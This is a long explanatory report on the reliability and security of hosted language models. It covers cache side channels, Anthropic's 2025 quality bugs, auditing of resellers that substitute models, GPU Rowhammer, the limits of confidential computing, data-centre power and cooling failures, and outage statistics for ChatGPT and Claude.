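Estimates of how much separate caches slow responses vary more. Gu and colleagues expected little loss because two customers' prompts seldom begin with the same long passage. *CachePrune* (2026) says that separation removes most of the benefit of caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separation increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

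How much separate caches add to the cost depends largely on how much text customers have in common. Coding agents begin every request with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. In a simulation of such traffic, Sun and colleagues found that giving each customer a completely separate cache raised the cost to between 2.3 and 3.1 times that of a shared cache. When customers shared a cache only for the public instructions, the cost rose by at most 2.5%.

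A provider could also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. The cache would still save computing power, but it would no longer save the customer time. The delay doesn't help if the bill shows how many tokens came from the cache.

Separating caches by customer is the best of these defences, but resellers can't easily adopt it. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with thousands of customers has to make some of them share a cache. vLLM has had a setting that separates caches by customer since version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), but Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered its customers an enforced equivalent. OpenRouter's customers can avoid the shared cache by supplying their own key for the provider, and Fahey found that this closed the leak.

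### Who could use each leak

A state or a large network operator is best placed to exploit packet sizes. It can record the traffic of millions of people, pay to train a classifier for each popular application and retrain it when the application changes. It also knows which subscriber is behind each connection. False alarms would make a match poor evidence against anyone, but an agency could use matches to choose whom to watch more closely. If the topic were rare, most of the people flagged would be innocent. AI agents may reveal more to such an observer. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could identify the agents a person uses and, from their use over time, infer private attributes.

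Someone on the same Wi-Fi sees far less traffic but may already suspect a particular person, which makes the classifier's alarms more reliable. If one in every 100 of that person's conversations is about the topic, about 92% of the alarms from the classifier in the worked example would be correct. The eavesdropper still needs thousands of sample conversations to build a classifier for the right application and topic. A colleague who uses the same medical or legal chatbot could collect them, but a stranger in a café probably wouldn't bother.

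Another customer can't see other users' packets and has to rely on a shared cache. That customer must know the exact opening of a prompt and test it before the cache discards it, and learns only that somebody sent it. This is a poor way to spy on a private person, but it is more useful to a company that wants to check whether a competitor's leaked instructions are genuine and in use. Anyone trying it would most likely do so through a reseller.

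## Can a customer tell whether the answer came from the right model, run correctly?

A hosted model can give worse answers than it should without an attack, an outage or an error message. Anthropic's Claude models did so in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

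### Three bugs that degraded Claude

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The router tends to keep a user on the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

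The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It made the servers occasionally give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips. When Claude chooses its next token, it considers only the most probable ones, which Anthropic found with a fast approximate method. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so that the most probable token was left out. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed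 they had fixed the underlying cause. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes, and switching on debugging tools could change it. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it affected some requests to two other models. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected by the second or third bug.

Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests also made the decline hard to measure. If misrouting made a wrong answer 10 percentage points more likely, a benchmark score would fall by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points.

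The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident record, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also said that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or load, but customers cannot directly check this.

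### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A customer might try to check a provider by sending the same prompt to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but many providers let customers set the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token. Even at this setting, which should make the answers identical, they often differ.

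The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that chips split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so their traffic can change a customer's answer even though no information passes between them.

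Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the sums independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26, so a provider would need considerably more chips to offer it to everyone.

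Differences between providers are even larger. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services hosting two small open models. With random sampling turned off, no service's output ever exactly matched that of the researchers' own copy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) found that even changes that should in theory be lossless flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of a model's benchmark results. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

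### Catching a substituted model

A provider or reseller can save money by secretly running a smaller model, or a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. It can do this for every request or only some. It can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Cai and colleagues tested the main ways of catching this, mostly on compressed models.

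| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model who made it | It gives its family at best, and a hidden instruction can usually make it claim another |
| Train a classifier on the style of the answers | About 50% correct, the same as guessing |
| Compare benchmark scores | 77.8% for a compressed Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, 78.2% for the original |
| Compare two sets of answers statistically | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model |
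| Compare the probabilities of each token | The most sensitive, but the auditor needs the weights and the provider has to reveal the probabilities |

The statistical comparison in the fourth row is called model equality testing. The auditor collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy, and measures how much more similar answers from the same source are than answers from different sources. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times, repeating the measurement each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. On smaller models, this test usually failed to detect the compressed version even when every answer came from it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive test, but neither it nor two older tests could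 reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models the paper covers.

Swapping in an entirely different model is easier to detect, and some resellers appear to do it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a fingerprinting program that sends selected questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, a rate that would produce about one false alarm in 24 cases.

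In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, which doesn't look like cost-cutting. The largest fall in accuracy came from a model that passed the identity check at all three resellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each reseller. The resellers may have used different settings or a common supplier, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. They treat a fingerprint as supporting evidence, not proof, of what a reseller ran or intended.

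A reseller that substitutes only some requests is harder to catch. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built an audit called IRIS for this case. It asks for random numbers or coin tosses, which models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. The substituted share is then:

share = (unusual answers seen − rate for the real model) / (rate for the substitute − rate for the real model)

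Suppose 2% of the real model's answers are unusual and 60% of the substitute's are. If 19.4% of a reseller's answers are unusual, the substitute is handling (19.4 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 30%, of the requests. At that share, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average. IRIS also wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough in advance. For smaller shares, halving the share roughly doubles the number of questions needed. If a reseller substitutes 5% of requests, an auditor needs 59 questions just to have a 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once.

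IRIS also compared companies that host the same open model and found a detectable difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which it attributes to compression and differences in the software that runs the model. A detected difference therefore doesn't show that either company is cheating. A test could also miss a substituted model, because other researchers have trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin note.

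All these audits need a trustworthy reference. A reseller's customer can use the official service, and anyone can download an open model. But a customer who buys a closed model directly from its maker can only compare its answers with the maker's own earlier ones. That customer can regularly test the model with a private set of questions from their own work. These tests would reveal a large drop in quality but not its cause, and they would probably have missed the Claude routing bug while it affected 0.8% of requests.

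### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also change a model after the server has loaded it correctly. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can drain charge from cells in nearby rows, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this attack, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

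Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this attack on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits they could flip. The effect of a flip depends on which part of a weight it changes. The exponent of a 16-bit weight sets its scale, and changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such change reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80% to under 0.1%. Two other flips, in less important bits, had almost no effect. The researchers made 50 attempts per model and reported the worst result, but eight attempts were usually enough.

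The attacker has to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed next to memory the attacker controls. Customers who only send prompts to a hosted model can't do this directly. The danger is greater where several tenants take turns on one GPU. People would also quickly notice a model that gets almost every answer wrong.

Nvidia's recommended defence was error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and many systems leave it off. It stopped GPUHammer but not the stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which hit the target's neighbouring rows harder. The new attack produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the A6000, and up to 23,500 times as many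 in a comparison between two different cards. With ECC on, it caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error disabled the card until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The researchers also took full control of the computer with ECC on.

The GPUThor results come from four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Large models mostly run on data-centre chips that use high-bandwidth memory instead. GPUHammer reports no flips on one such chip, the A100, though its researchers tried only their weaker attack. OSG (2026), a security notice to research computing centres, reports that Nvidia updated its guidance in August after the GPUThor findings.

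### How confidential computing works

Auditors can only use a server's answers to infer what it is running. With confidential computing, the hardware provides evidence of what is running, and the server's owner is also kept from reading the prompts and weights. It works in four steps.

1. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the computer's owner and its operating system see only scrambled data. With a confidential GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, data also has to cross from the processor to the GPU. As Chutes, a company that uses these chips, describes it, the driver encrypts the data before the transfer and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.
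2. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes in protected registers. This is called a measured boot. Changing one character of the software gives a completely different hash.
3. The processor signs these hashes with a private key built into the chip. Flashbots' *TEE engineering Part 1* calls the result an attestation report. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If the hashes include the file of weights, the report also identifies the model.
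4. A separate key server checks the report and releases the keys for the weights or the customer's data only if the software is on the approved list.

Confidential computing slows inference modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one H100 with 64 requests at a time, it reduced throughput by 2.9% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. It is harder to get the provider to offer attestation and publish enough about its software for customers to know which hashes to expect.

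Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device automatically checks the servers and encrypts a request only for those that attest to software listed in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software. But Apple makes the chips, sets up the servers and runs them, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that outsiders can't independently verify Apple's process for keeping the hardware sound.

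### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat these protections cheaply. One attack, Battering RAM, uses a module that cost KU Leuven's researchers less than 50 euros. The module sits between the processor and the memory and secretly redirects memory addresses. According to Intel, this lets an attacker read and write protected data. SecurityWeek reports that no software update can fix the problem.

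Battering RAM works only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer DDR5 with second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. Their device only observes the encrypted traffic, but the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. They used it to recover an Intel attestation key, which let them sign a report for any software on any machine. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran a language-model application with no protection, while the checks still passed. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

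The chip makers don't regard these as flaws they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because AMD's protection isn't meant to cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. That position is reasonable for a company that owns its chips and guards its own building. Confidential computing still protects that company's customers from remote intruders and from administrators who never touch the machines.

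The situation is much less reassuring if the provider rents its servers, because one reason to use confidential computing on rented servers is to avoid having to trust their owner. A provider may decide to trust a large cloud company anyway, since it has a reputation to lose and can be sued. Chuang and colleagues mainly attacked networks that lack this reassurance because they let anonymous strangers contribute servers and accept attestation as sufficient proof.

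An ordinary attestation report doesn't include the machine's location, so a customer can't tell whether it is in a guarded data centre or a workshop. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature from the company that runs the building. Intel has a simpler scheme, in which a cloud company signs a list of the machines it owns. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that both schemes depend on the company's records. If someone takes a listed machine out of the building, it can keep producing valid proofs until the listing expires or the company removes it.

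### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software and, if the hashes cover them, the weights, but it doesn't show that either works well. The hash will match even if the model is inaccurate or has hidden behaviour from its training. Two of the three Claude bugs came from software and settings that Anthropic had installed itself, so the servers would have attested to them correctly. The routing bug sent requests to the wrong servers, but these were still genuine Anthropic servers.

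The attestation report also describes the machine as it was at startup, so it wouldn't show that a bit had flipped in memory an hour later. Nvidia's confidential mode reduces that risk by giving each GPU to only one customer's virtual machine. Attestation doesn't guarantee that the model will be available, because the owner of the server can switch it off at any time.

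## How much power and cooling does inference need, and what happens when they fail?

A server also stops answering when it loses power or gets too hot. A single prompt uses very little electricity, but the largest AI sites can now draw more power than San Diego uses on average. The newest chips produce heat so fast that they may have to slow down or shut off within seconds of a cooling pump stopping.

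### From a prompt to an agent's task

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published measurement of the energy a prompt uses, taken from the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 58% of this energy. Another 10% went to idle machines kept ready for traffic peaks and breakdowns, and the rest went to ordinary processors, memory, power conversion and cooling. The figure excludes training, data storage, the outside network and the user's device.

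Half of all prompts used more than the median of 0.24 Wh, and some may have used far more, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would probably understate Gemini's total consumption.

The same median prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, or roughly a litre per kilowatt-hour. This figure includes water used to cool the data centres but not water used by power stations. Mistral's life-cycle assessment gives 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, more than 170 times as much, probably in part because it counts more uses of water.

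Longer tasks need much more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system, excluding idle machines.

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
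| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The values lower in the table have less evidence behind them. Five independent estimates for an ordinary chat answer agree within a factor of 1.8, but nine of the ten figures behind the reasoning value come from a single modelling study. The value for one agent task comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather alone.

In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Hausfather analysed eight weeks of Claude Code logs. The 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these were earlier text that the model reread from its cache at each step. Rereading takes much less energy than processing new text, but no provider publishes how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, matching the ratio of their prices, and also tried values from 1% to 25%. Hausfather's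 typical session used about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for another programmer's, and reflects heavier use of agents than most people's.

An agent can also waste energy while it waits for its tools. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A provider can fill most of those pauses with other customers' requests, so the waste on a busy commercial service should be far smaller. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

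These differences matter for the grid. By Bahi's figures, a billion short chat answers a day need an average of 14 megawatts (MW). If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, those tasks would need about 63,000 MW, close to the average draw expected of all the world's data centres in 2026.

### Racks and sites

A rack of conventional servers draws 10 to 20 kilowatts, according to Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads*. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts (valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*). For their successor, the fridge-sized Vera Rubin NVL72, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, equal to the average power consumption of nearly 190 American homes.

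SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI site on Epoch AI's list, with 1,246 MW of computing hardware. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW, and Oracle's Abilene site, which OpenAI uses, has 824 MW. The 99 listed sites total 15,700 MW, or 20,400 MW with cooling and other overhead, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Actual consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The sites both train and serve models, and the figures don't separate the two uses.

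Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). That ranking, from early November, still listed Colossus 2 at only 946 MW.

Estimates of the overhead also vary. Nvidia says that roughly 30% of an AI site's power is lost in conversion, distribution and cooling before it reaches the GPUs. Google reports that overhead adds an average of 9% to its servers' power consumption. Nvidia uses its figure to promote more efficient equipment, and the two companies distinguish overhead from computing differently.

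### How heat leaves a chip

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through a metal cold plate on each chip and picks up heat. The coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop, which holds the building's water. Because the two liquids never mix, the operator can keep the coolant near the chips clean and at the right pressure.

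The building's water carries the heat outside, where the operator can release it in several ways. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which cools the rest. A dry cooler blows outside air over the pipes and uses almost no water, but it works only when the air is cooler than the liquid. A chiller works like a large refrigerator, so it can cool the water even on a hot day, but it uses a lot of electricity.

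Nvidia's current racks accept coolant at 45 °C, which is warmer than the outside air in most places. A site can therefore often do without chillers, which saves electricity and removes one machine that can fail, but it still depends on its pumps. Many liquid-cooled servers also use air to cool some parts, so those sites must keep two cooling systems running.

### The seconds after a pump stops

An air-cooled data centre can usually run for at least a minute, and often several, after its cooling stops. Liquid-cooled machines have less time. *1972-TRP, Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, a US society of heating and cooling engineers, cites tests in which fully loaded servers had to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped. Those servers had a rated heat output of at most 160 watts, whereas a single AI chip can now exceed 1,000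 watts.

A simple calculation shows why there is so little time. The time that a given amount of water takes to warm up is:

time = mass × specific heat × temperature rise / power

Suppose a 120-kilowatt rack heats a loop containing 200 kilograms of water, and nothing removes the heat. Heating a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, so the water warms by 10 °C in 200 × 4,186 × 10 / 120,000 seconds, or about 70 seconds. At 227 kilowatts, the same rise takes about 37 seconds.

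This example assumes that the water keeps circulating, as it would if only the building's outer loop failed. If the pump beside the rack stops, each chip heats only the liquid in its own cold plate. A 1,000-watt chip would warm 50 grams of water in its plate by 10 °C in about two seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a powerful chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells this protection, but the warning is credible if the flow stops completely.

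A chip that overheats first slows itself down and then switches off. This protects the chip but not the service, because losing one chip stops the whole copy of the model it was helping to run.

Engineers can gain time by adding water to the loop, for example in a small tank, and they normally install a spare distribution unit. Losing one of several pumps does much less harm than losing them all. The remaining weakness is the pumps' power supply. ASHRAE warns that sites often don't connect pumps and chillers to their backup batteries. When the grid fails at such a site, the chips keep running at full power on batteries while the coolant stands still, so the pumps need batteries too.

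### Batteries, generators and what operators leave out

When the mains power fails, most data centres switch immediately to batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which last only a few minutes. In that time, generators, usually diesel, start up and then power the site for as long as it has fuel.

Both stages become difficult at the largest sites. Batteries must supply 83 megawatt-hours to run a 1,000 MW site for five minutes. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the same site would then need about 250,000 litres an hour. In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, Lawrence (2026) describes how a blackout in Spain in early 2025 overwhelmed fuel suppliers and left an Airbus data centre in Madrid critically short of diesel. Generators protect a site much better from a local fault than from a long regional blackout, when nearby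 hospitals and factories also need diesel deliveries.

Some AI companies have considered leaving out emergency generators for training. A training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after a power cut, so the company loses time and some work. Leaving out generators is less suitable for inference, because customers are waiting for answers. But many sites run both training and inference, and an operator who wants to move chips from training to inference needs backup power for all of them.

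Lawrence, who directs research at the Uptime Institute, expects most builders to keep paying for backup because the chips cost so much more than the power equipment that leaving them idle is expensive. In early 2024, long outages at a site without redundant power cost Applied Digital more than $60 million in lost cryptocurrency mining production. The Uptime Institute certifies resilient data centres, so it benefits from this view, though the argument about cost is sound.

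### Gas turbines near Memphis

Some operators don't use the grid as their main power supply. SpaceXAI wanted power for Colossus 2 sooner than the grid could deliver it, so it assembled portable gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that state regulators had counted 69 turbines by July 2026, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

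This arrangement removes the dependence on a distant power station or transmission line. Each turbine supplies only about 26 MW on average, so the failure of one makes little difference. But they all need gas, so an interruption to a shared fuel supply could stop them all at once. The spare capacity may also be small. If cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%, as Epoch AI estimates for such sites, Colossus 2 could need about 1,500 to 1,870 MW at full load.

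The turbines have also created a legal risk. Mississippi allowed the company to run them for up to a year without air permits because they were portable. In April, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A court order could therefore cut the power to one of the world's largest AI sites even if no equipment had failed.

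The neighbours complain about noise and pollution. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that nitrogen dioxide levels near Colossus 1, the company's older Memphis site, rose sharply after it installed gas turbines. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, so a dispute between one AI company and its neighbours can affect a competitor that relies on its data centre.

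### Cooling failures

The best-documented recent cooling failure stopped trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours on 28 November 2025. CME rents space in a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors didn't follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, although the site never lost power.

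The first attempts to repair the fault made it worse, and several chillers failed. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the building, about two decades old, lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the mistake. CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it, because early information suggested the outage would be short. Data centre operators often aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so a ten-hour outage would exceed the total allowed over a century.

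Spare chillers don't help much if the same mistake disables them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* points out that redundant chillers often share controls, pipes, power feeds and operating procedures.

A similar fault occurred at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research centre. An inverter, which turns battery power into mains current, blew and disabled one UPS. The laboratory had three sets of chillers and water pumps, but all of them then shut down. The room overheated, and staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. The laboratory's account leaves open why the UPS hadn't switched to the generators and why all three sets had stopped (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025).

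Hot weather can cause similar trouble. In June 2026, chillers failed in the data centre of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, during record heat. The hospital had to postpone some appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). None of these three incidents involved a public AI model, but operators of a site full of liquid-cooled AI racks would have had less time to react.

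### A battery fire and two near-blackouts

Backup power equipment can itself cause outages and data loss. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. The fire burned for about 22 hours and took 647 government systems offline, some for weeks. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' work, stored on a shared drive that had no copy elsewhere.

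A provider that kept customers' files and conversations in only one building would lose them permanently in such a fire, though it could reload a model's weights from another site. Moving the batteries away from the servers, as the workers in Daejeon were doing, limits what a battery fire can reach.

Data centres can also endanger the grid that supplies them. When the voltage fluctuates, a site may protect its equipment by disconnecting and running on its own batteries and generators. If many sites do this at once, power stations suddenly produce far more electricity than anyone is using, which can force generators offline and cause a blackout. Lawrence reports that this nearly happened in Ireland in December 2022 and in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the US, in July 2024.

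Grid operators in several countries are writing rules that require data centres to tolerate larger voltage changes and to disconnect more gradually. The rules should make regional blackouts less likely, but each site will have to stay connected during disturbances when it would previously have disconnected.

It is hard to tell whether power and cooling failures are becoming more common. Uptime Institute surveys show a gradual decline in the share of organisations that had a serious outage in the previous three years. DCD's October 2026 report, *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, draws on a register of incidents. Both can be right, because total incidents can rise with the number of sites even as each site becomes safer.

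### Attacks on building controls

An attacker could overheat a data centre remotely. Operators run chillers, pumps, valves and circuit breakers through networked building-management systems, and an intruder who controlled one of these systems could stop the pumps, change a temperature setting or hide an alarm. The effect could be similar to that of the CME failure, in which putting the cooling towers into the wrong state caused a ten-hour outage.

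In January 2022, the security company Cyble reported that more than 20,000 consoles for managing data-centre cooling, backup power and racks were reachable from the open internet, some with default passwords. The count is weak evidence about large AI sites, which may keep such systems on private networks. But maintenance contractors often need remote access, and an attacker who steals a contractor's login can use it to enter a private network.

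The main defence is to keep building controls on a separate network and require strong authentication for every remote login. Simple local safeguards add protection that doesn't depend on the network. For example, a thermostat wired directly to a pump can start it regardless of the central computer's commands, and staff can practise running the plant by hand.

### Attacks that cause power spikes

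Researchers have studied another method, known as a power attack, since at least 2014. Servers rarely all run at full power at once, so an operator can connect more of them than the power supply could support if they did. An attacker who rents many servers could make them all work hard at the same time and overload a circuit, which would trip a breaker and cut power to every server on it. The sudden heat could also strain the cooling.

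AI chips make this idea more plausible because their power use already changes abruptly. Nvidia says that training can change a site's demand by megawatts as thousands of chips start and stop together, and that inference causes sharp bursts of demand. Sty says these swings strain pumps and cooling loops even when nobody intends harm.

Customers of a hosted model have much less control over its power use than someone who rents whole servers. They can't choose which rack handles their prompts, and the gateway limits how many they can send. A busy chip also already runs near its usual power, so more requests mostly wait in the queue. Using prompts to overload the power supply would be more likely to work on a lightly used service with a tightly limited supply.

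Operators can stop most power attacks by capping each chip's power, which can have very little effect on speed. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, limits between 400 and 600 watts per GPU did not slow a reasoning workload, but a 300-watt limit slowed it sharply. Nvidia's newest racks can also store about six times as much energy as the previous generation, which smooths brief peaks before they reach the building's supply.

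There appears to be no public case of an attacker stopping a commercial AI service through its building controls or with a deliberate power spike. Operators seldom publish detailed causes of outages, so an unreported case is possible. Power attacks are known from test equipment and simulations. The failures with known causes came from wrong procedures, broken parts, heat and fire. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, an analysis by the consultancy BRG, also attributes data centre outages increasingly to operational complexity rather than attackers.

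## Why do hosted models go down when nobody attacks them?

Anthropic reported that Claude's website was unavailable for about 13 hours in the 90 days to 4 September 2026, and OpenAI reported about eight hours for ChatGPT. Many of the outages that the companies have explained began when routine work, such as a configuration change or a repair, affected far more servers than the engineers intended.

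### How often the main services fail

OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) publish their availability on status pages, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* compared the two companies' figures on 4 September. The hours in brackets are what the downtime would total over a full year at the same rate.

| Period | ChatGPT | OpenAI's programming interface | Claude's website | Claude's programming interface | Source |
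|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% (8 hours) | 99.99% (1 hour) | – | – | OpenAI |
| 90 days to 10 June | – | – | 98.82% (103 hours) | 99.17% (73 hours) | Anthropic |
| 90 days to 26 August | – | – | 99.36% (56 hours) | 99.46% (47 hours) | Anthropic |
| 90 days to 4 September | 99.64% (32 hours) | 99.94% (5 hours) | 99.4% (53 hours) | 99.5% (44 hours) | Notebookcheck |

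These percentages are averages over all models, subscription levels and types of error, so a particular customer can fare much worse. On 5 June, for example, several Claude models began returning errors at 15:08 UTC. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5 took 2 hours and 21 minutes.

The percentages also seem to leave out milder failures. OpenAI's page gave its programming tool Codex 100% for the 90 days to 4 September, but OpenAI's postmortems describe errors in Codex on 23 and 25 July. OpenAI probably doesn't count incidents it classes as "degraded performance", the label it gave a brief fault in March (*Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex*, 2026).

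Status pages can also be updated late or become unreachable. Notebookcheck found that users' complaints about the outages of 3 September rose before the official entries appeared. On 14 August, an invalid security certificate kept people from reaching Anthropic's status page for about three hours.

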